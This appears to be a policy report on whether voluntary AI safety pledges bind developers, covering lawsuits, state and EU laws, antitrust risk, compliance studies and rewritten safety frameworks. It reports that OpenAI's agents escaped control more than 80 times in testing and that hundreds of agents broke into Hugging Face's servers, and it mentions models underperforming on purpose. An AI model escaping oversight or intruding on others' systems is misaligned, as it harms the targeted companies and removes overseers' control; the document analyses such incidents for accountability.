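California's case against OpenAI resembles a test of voluntary commitments. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If a court agrees that the assurances were misleading,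 the lack of a penalty in any pledge will not protect OpenAI.

The state relies on California's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. Under the unfair competition law, it must show that the statements were likely to deceive members of the public, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The number of violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. Penalties of that size could deter a developer from breaking its promises, although a court would first have to decide how to count misleading statements about AI safety.

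According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. That might be a good argument against the nuisance claim if no developer knows how to prevent such escapes. It is a weaker reply to the deception claim, because a company that knew the problem was unsolved could have told the public.

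In the investigation so far, OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it had not disclosed voluntarily. California complains that the company supplied little detail about these incidents beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on any of these allegations.

### Contracts, investors and private plaintiffs

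A contract lets the person who received a promise enforce it. The joint pledges do not give customers this right. A bank that uses Claude, for example, is not a party to the accord and gave nothing in exchange for it. But the bank could ask Anthropic to put the same promise in their contract, with a right to end the contract early if no auditor reports by June. Consumers can rarely negotiate such terms, and standard terms usually limit what the company owes them.

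States can also bargain with developers. California could do so in 2025 because OpenAI needed its attorney general's approval to restructure. He gave it after the company signed a binding agreement that included safety and security commitments. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

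Securities law becomes more important as developers sell shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company knew it was false. Once the shares are trading, an investor who sues over a misleading statement generally has to prove intent or recklessness, and that the statement caused a loss. The SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI, but neither was an AI developer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", a phrase Duball quotes from a Reuters report.

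Such warnings inform investors and protect the company from accusations that it hid the risk. A lawyer preparing a share offering would probably also replace "we will not release a model above this threshold" with "we intend to evaluate whether safeguards are appropriate". Punishing false promises can therefore make companies promise less. Outsiders may lose more from the vaguer wording than they gain from its accuracy, because nobody can check whether the company has followed it.

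Private plaintiffs have also sued over the agents' escapes. In a class action over the Hugging Face incident, a law firm and a non-profit group accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime statute. They don't need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because breaking into a computer is unlawful whatever the company said beforehand.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They want the court to halt further development of frontier models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to counter the practice it challenges, which may help the groups.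 They can win an injunction or the return of money, but not damages.

Much of the evidence in the groups' complaint comes from the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Using such warnings against developers may make them less candid. But a company that publicly predicts grave harm and keeps developing AI has little ground to object when a court asks what it did to prevent that harm.

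Customers and staff can punish a company without having to prove that it broke a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI lost prominent researchers, but it still had not kept the promise, and the people most likely to insist on it had left.

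### Laws that turn promises into duties

Several governments have moved to co-regulation, in which developers must write down what they will do about severe risks. Some of these governments can punish a developer that doesn't do what it wrote.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
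| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Document models and summarise training data; for the most powerful, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Time limit for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets specific limits |
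| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, according to the governor | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial services department | European Commission |
| Penalties so far | Apparently none | None possible yet | Apparently none |

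#### California

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

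The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) lists a developer's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" as an offence, so breaking a commitment that was voluntary in Seoul in 2024 can lead to a fine in California. The other offences include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making certain false statements.

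A company can still rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and explain why it made the change, but sets no minimum level of safety for the new version. A developer that secretly broke a promise to pause would face a penalty, but it could avoid one by openly deleting the promise first.

Vague wording can protect a company even while its framework is in force. A violation is hard to prove when the company wrote the rule and also gets the first chance to explain it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

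The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The hundreds of agents that broke into another company's servers had apparently caused neither. The State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators chose this limit through late amendments, which restricted some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Legislators also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

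Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. One argument for the narrower law is that California can learn from it before imposing stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about risks and let the state check companies' claims, but they want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If developers are not required to report the best-known loss of control so far, the law has a serious weakness as a way to gather evidence.

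SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant responsibility inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the protection might not have covered the three OpenAI researchers' communications with METR, even if every message was about safety. The law also does not require an outside audit, although an earlier draft would have made audits compulsory from 2030.

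#### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, as a summary by the law firm Davis Polk explains. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. A developer that ignores that deadline will not break any law by doing so, but from 1 January it can break New York law by failing to publish a framework.

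New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in having a permanent office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can also write rules. It could therefore fill gaps as incidents reveal them, whereas California would generally need a new statute. The maximum penalty is small for a frontier developer, although sources disagree on the amount. The governor's office announced $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

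Illinois has since enacted a similar law requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. For Alphabet, the maximum would be three per cent of revenue, or about $12 billion, which is 12,000 times the Californian maximum for one violation. If a violation had a one-in-four chance of being detected and drew the full fine, the expected loss would be $3 billion. The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, but one per cent of it would still be $120 million.

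The EU's AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which nobody can do under the four joint pledges.

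A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signers commit to safety frameworks, reports on each model and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies.

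Developers benefit from signing because the Commission can rely on the code to judge compliance and must consider their commitments under it when setting a fine. This gives them a reason to make specific promises, which deception law discourages. It is too early to know whether enforcement will make companies keep their promises. The Commission's power to fine began only in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

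### Whether federal law will displace the states

Federal pre-emption would remove state duties by making federal law the only law on the subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and other agencies to look for ways around them. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, though an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can.

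The Federal Communications Commission had suggested that it might use its powers to override state AI laws. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed this in a joint letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. State duties therefore remain in force for now, but a developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has to consider that Congress may replace those duties, perhaps with weaker ones.

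Companies can also challenge state laws themselves. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In its filing, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Nine months later, xAI signed the White House accord, which includes no commitment to disclose training data publicly.

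### An industry body that could discipline its members

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed another source of penalties: an American-led standards body that would test frontier models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American securities brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

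FINRA is a private organisation funded by its member firms, but its power comes from law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can inspect their records and fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled broker loses most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

An AI self-regulatory body without similar legal backing would have little to threaten developers with. If it expelled a developer for releasing an untested model, the developer could keep selling the model and say publicly that it disagreed with the tests. To deter this, the body would need compulsory membership, access to unreleased models and the power to delay a release. Governments or large customers could apply some of that pressure by buying only from members in good standing, but a developer with enough other buyers might accept losing those sales.

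Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix what testers find. Rubio-Licht adds that a developer whose model fails should have to repair it or keep it off the market.

The law limits when a private body can hold such powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably could not hold this power without government review. An AI equivalent would therefore probably need oversight from a public agency with enough expertise to overrule its tests. Many supporters of self-regulation say governments lack that expertise.

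The accord reached two weeks after the reports created no such body. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals would test each other rigorously, but they would also see each other's unreleased products, which worries competition lawyers and security staff.

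### When keeping a joint promise is the legal risk

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. Developers therefore face an added legal risk if they keep some joint promises, but not if they break them.

Subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, made an illegal agreement to hold back their products, the Associated Press reported that month. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement. Similar public statements by several executives are usually not enough, because each executive might have reached the same view independently. They would also need to show that slower development harmed them.

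Good intentions are a limited defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If laboratories agreed to pause for six months for safety, a court could reject their defence for the same reason.

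A meeting at the White House does not make an agreement lawful. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that informal approval by federal officials gave the companies no immunity.

Most of what the accord requires carries much less antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against their harm to competition, and a shared definition of a competent audit does not stop anyone from releasing a better model. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. The risk is greatest for a private agreement on when to release models or how much to invest, although such an agreement would also do the most to relieve a developer's fear of being overtaken.

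Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, since companies can share test methods under existing law but would want protection before agreeing on a pace of development. In 2015, Congress granted a limited, temporary exemption to companies that share information about cyber threats.

A broad antitrust exemption could let the largest developers agree on safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford, or slow down together whenever they wanted to avoid competing. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could state which information laboratories may exchange and whether an outside body should collect it. It would not stop private plaintiffs from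 suing, so a company considering a joint pause would still have to judge how likely a court was to agree with the guidance.

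## Whether commitments have changed what AI developers do

A company can keep a commitment without changing what it does. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 that described how outside experts had attacked the model. Four months later, it promised the White House that it would test and report on future models in much the same way. OpenAI could have kept this promise by continuing its existing practice.

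A commitment has an effect only if the developer acts differently because of it. Researchers cannot observe how the developer would have acted without the commitment, so they have to estimate this, for instance from the company's behaviour before it signed or from a similar company that never signed.

Studies of commitments can measure adoption, disclosure, conduct or outcomes. Suppose a developer promises to protect its model weights from theft. Publishing a security policy is adoption, and telling the public that only 40 employees can access the weights is disclosure. Cutting the number of employees with access from 400 to 40 is conduct, and a theft that fails as a result is an outcome. The distinction matters because a company can adopt a policy and describe it well without changing its conduct, and better conduct may still not prevent theft. Most research on AI commitments concerns adoption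 and disclosure.

### Compliance with the 2023 pledge

The most complete study covers all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest, many of which were in doubt because the pledge is vague.

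The average score was 52 per cent according to the published abstract, and 53 per cent in the body of the paper. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. They averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent.

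Some points were easy to earn. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. Every company also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight promises was to report publicly, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. The zeros for weight security therefore don't show that 11 companies left their models unprotected, and some of the 11 mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. But each security indicator was met by at least one company,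 so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

A point is weak evidence too, because the researchers accepted the claims in the companies' documents as true. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Dario Amodei has conceded the general problem with such documents, writing of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

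### Why early signers scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues doubt that signing two months earlier explains the first group's better compliance, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

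The figures allow a rough test, because six of the July signers had joined the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 and one had not.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, in the Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
| Signed July 2023, outside the forum | Inflection | 37% |
| Signed September 2023 | Eight companies | 45% |
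| Signed July 2024 | Apple | 13% |

Inflection signed on the first day but scored below the average of the September group. The early signers' advantage comes entirely from six large developers that had safety staff, research to publish and a lot of public attention. This pattern is consistent with a selection effect, in which the companies already differed before any of them signed.

The test is crude. Inflection is a single company, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, so Inflection's low score may be weak evidence about early signing. The forum may also be partly a product of the pledge. Four companies founded it in the same month that they promised to set up or join such a body, and it has since published guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments. If the pledge worked through the forum, treating membership as a difference that predates the pledge hides some of the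 pledge's effect.

The larger problem is that the study includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before July 2023, so it can rank the signers but cannot estimate how signing affected any of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did because of it. Such reports would help, though each company would be judging its own motives.

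### What the Seoul deadline produced

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a better comparison because they set a date for publishing a safety policy, which anyone can check. Only three of the 16 original signers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By early 2025, ten of the 16 had published one, as had two of the four companies that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all twelve, counting xAI's draft. Of the other eight signers, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

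Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first half of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge's deadline. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, since the European Union was drafting a code that would call for one, but the pledge seems at least to have led them to publish sooner.

However, publishing a document is an easy standard to meet. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the signers, including Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised. Missing the deadline also had few consequences. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

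Five of the seven signers in the same Index have a framework, while the two companies in it that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, do not. Where a company is based may matter more than whether it signed, because Z.ai, which is Chinese like the two non-signers, signed and has not published one either.

A published framework also does not show that staff follow it. The Index records that Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" theirs and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. For Anthropic, it cites the company's own answer to a survey.

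### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the fourth edition of these grades, in July 2026, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, safety benchmarks, press investigations and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew well. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

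| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- | F |
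| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Existential safety here means a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety. The gap could mean that public pressure gets companies to disclose information more easily than it gets them to do harder work, or simply that the experts set a higher standard for existential safety.

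The experts found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. OpenAI told the institute that some outside testing finished only after staff across the company had begun using the model.

The top grade has barely changed since the first edition. Anthropic led that edition with a C, and the other five companies received D+ or lower, according to *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Between December 2025 and July 2026, one company's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and between the two editions the institute added a new expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Expectations may also rise as models become more dangerous, so a company would have to do more each year to keep the same grade.

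The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also set no fixed weights, so experts could grade the same evidence differently, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. The score also reflects the institute's own campaigning, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. In 2026, the year its grade fell to F, xAI left the survey unanswered for the first time, so the experts had less evidence to grade.

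These choices make the Index a reasonable guide to how informed critics rank the companies, but it is a poor test of commitments because it grades safety practices whether or not the companies promised them.

### How three developers rewrote their safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

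| Developer | What it dropped or weakened | What it added | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind | Public safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review | Unclear thresholds, little government action, and safeguards that no company can build alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fixed requirements: it may relax some if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Research on newer risks, such as models that underperform on purpose | A rival's release can change the overall level of risk |
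| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The commitment to hold back a model until protections were ready | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use | One company's protections achieve little unless others match them |

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In explaining why it changed the policy, Anthropic said its thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

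Some of the safeguards for later models also looked unachievable. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but says it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

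In effect, Anthropic dropped a promise about its conduct and added several about disclosure. The new goals are explicitly not hard commitments, though the company says it will publicly grade its own progress. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it then revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new wording for the thresholds on automated AI research and on biological and chemical weapons. A company may rewrite a threshold because it has learned what the old one missed or because its models are about to reach it, and an outsider who has only the two texts cannot tell which.

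When OpenAI announced the exception, it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was relaxing a requirement, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions make the exception narrower than it may appear from the table. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

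Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the Index's experts, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The documents support only the weaker claim that a company now allows itself to proceed where it once promised to stop. Still, all of the changes reduce what a company must do when its rivals are careless, which is when a promise to hold back would matter most.

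People close to the subject disagree about how to judge such revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending Anthropic's change, argues that readers should ask whether the new rules are better, without presuming that change is bad. It adds that if every correction brings an outcry, companies will write timid policies and leave their mistakes in place. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's staff had always presented the policy as unconditional, and that making it depend on other companies was a massive change. Both views can be right, because the new policy may be more realistic even though anyone who relied on the old one, such as an employee who joined because of it, lost something.

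Five developers published or expanded their frameworks as compliance deadlines approached under the American and European laws discussed earlier, so the voluntary pledges may account for little of the added material. The frameworks have become fuller, but their promises to stop have become weaker.

### Cases where a promise may have changed a decision

The best-documented case is Anthropic's filter against help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company says its 2023 policy improved. Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025, before it had established that any model had crossed the policy's threshold. The order of events supports the company's account, because it wrote the rule more than a year before it put the safeguards in place.

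Other explanations are possible. No developer wants its chatbot implicated in a biological attack, and Anthropic says that some competitors introduced similar filters. They might have copied Anthropic, which would be a further effect of its policy, or reached the same conclusion from the same test results. Anthropic had also changed the policy shortly beforehand to fit what it could manage. A revision dated 14 May 2025 narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The policy still seems to have influenced what the company built.

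Anthropic also made a smaller promise about testing those filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for defeating them that would match or beat all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties held between April and September. The goal was specific and Anthropic met it early. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, designed the comparison and declared success, and it had said at the start that it already had a promising technical approach.

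Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, but METR's staff had arrived a month earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the company has begun working with such evaluators since the promise, which could wrongly suggest that the promise brought them in. If the promise had an effect, it probably contributed to the better terms that followed.

Restricted releases are even harder to attribute to commitments. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in 2026 after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of restraint, but a company with no policy might do the same if it feared lawsuits or the anger of governments and banks. When Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to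 have it suspended within days. The order's effect on access is obvious, unlike any effect the commitments had on the earlier voluntary restriction.

In the most recent case, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had published a system card concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. On 30 November its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic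 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic held back nine months after deleting the promise that would have required it to. The sequence is consistent with a policy that works, since a threshold came first and restraint followed within three weeks. But Amodei presents the company's steps as showing his belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt, and does not say that the policy forced them. Anthropic was also facing a federal investigation and several lawsuits, and was preparing to sell shares publicly. It had just released a new model, so a pause may have hurt it less in November than it would have in October. A better test would be whether Anthropic still waits after a competitor releases a stronger model.

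Amodei offers a different account of how promises work, which he calls the race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, and he has a strong interest in its being true. If he is right, the effect of a commitment is harder to measure, because one company's promise would also improve practices at the rivals it is compared with.

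### A study that could isolate the effect

The September accord offers a chance to do better than the 2023 study. Researchers could record what the six signers do before the deadline of 31 December, along with two large developers that did not sign, Microsoft and Amazon, and measure all eight again a year later. They would then calculate:

effect of signing = change among signers − change among non-signers

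Suppose an auditor confirms that signers had 40 per cent of the promised controls in place before the deadline and 70 per cent afterwards, while non-signers went from 30 to 50 per cent. The signers improved by 30 points and ended up 20 points ahead, but the estimated effect of the commitment is only 10 points, because the non-signers improved by 20 points without promising anything.

That estimate would be fragile because two companies are a very small comparison group, and Microsoft made promises of its own in the Paris Call. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the day after the deadline, so the researchers would have to focus on practices the law does not require, such as hiring an external auditor. If Amazon hired one because its competitors had, the researchers would count the accord's influence on Amazon as evidence against the accord.

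A lottery would better show whether commitments change what companies do. Each of the six companies would list ten safety measures it already intends to complete within a year, such as logging every action of its internal agents. An outside body would pick five at random from each list, and the company would publicly commit to completing those by a deadline. The other five would stay on its internal plan. Auditors with confidential access would check all 60 measures at the start, at the deadline and six months later, against criteria fixed before the draw. Because chance would decide which measures became public commitments, neither the company's character nor the difficulty of the work would explain a large difference between the two groups.

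If the companies finished 24 of the 30 public measures on time and 18 of the 30 private ones, publicity would appear to raise the on-time completion rate by 20 percentage points. With so few measures, chance could plausibly produce a gap that large, so the lottery would need several rounds or more companies. Staff might also neglect the private measures to finish the public ones, which the auditors could check for by comparing the total completed with earlier years. The companies would have to leave urgent safeguards out of the lottery and adopt them all.

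A lottery could not test a promise to pause, because the occasion is too rare and the stakes are too high. The best available evidence would be internal records made before anyone knew the outcome of the decision. A developer could write down its planned release date and its reasons before it tests a model, then record every later change and who asked for it. If an auditor found that a launch had moved from March to June, and that the minutes listed a failed threshold as the reason before any regulator or customer had complained, that would be stronger evidence that the policy caused the delay than any of the public cases provides.

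## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Older industries offer some of the comparisons that AI lacks. Some chemical plants, factories and websites joined voluntary schemes while similar ones stayed out, and outsiders could measure how both groups behaved. Because membership was not random, researchers still have to rule out selection effects before crediting a scheme with any difference between the groups.

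### Responsible Care and chemical pollution

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and industry polls found that only people living near a plant distinguished between companies. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes have emerged only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control.

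The chemical industry's main American trade association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code lists more than 100 management practices but sets no targets for results. Its section on pollution calls for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply just by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described this approach as lenient, with no threat of punishment behind it.

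King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using a federal register in which both members and non-members had to report toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members polluted more than comparable firms at the start and then improved more slowly.

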